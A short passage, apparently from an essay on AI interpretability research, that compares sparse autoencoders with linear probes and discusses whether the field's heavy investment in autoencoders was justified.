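Sparse autoencoders were a more ambitious method than these alternatives. A linear probe can detect only concepts its maker has chosen in advance, whereas an autoencoder seemed to offer a list of all the concepts a model was using. Smith and colleagues write that the field's large investment made most sense if the method could transform the rest of interpretability research. That fits the view that researchers are drawn to interesting ideas, which isn't necessarily a mistake. A method with a small chance of such a result can deserve a lot of study, provided that researchers also test it early against simpler alternatives.
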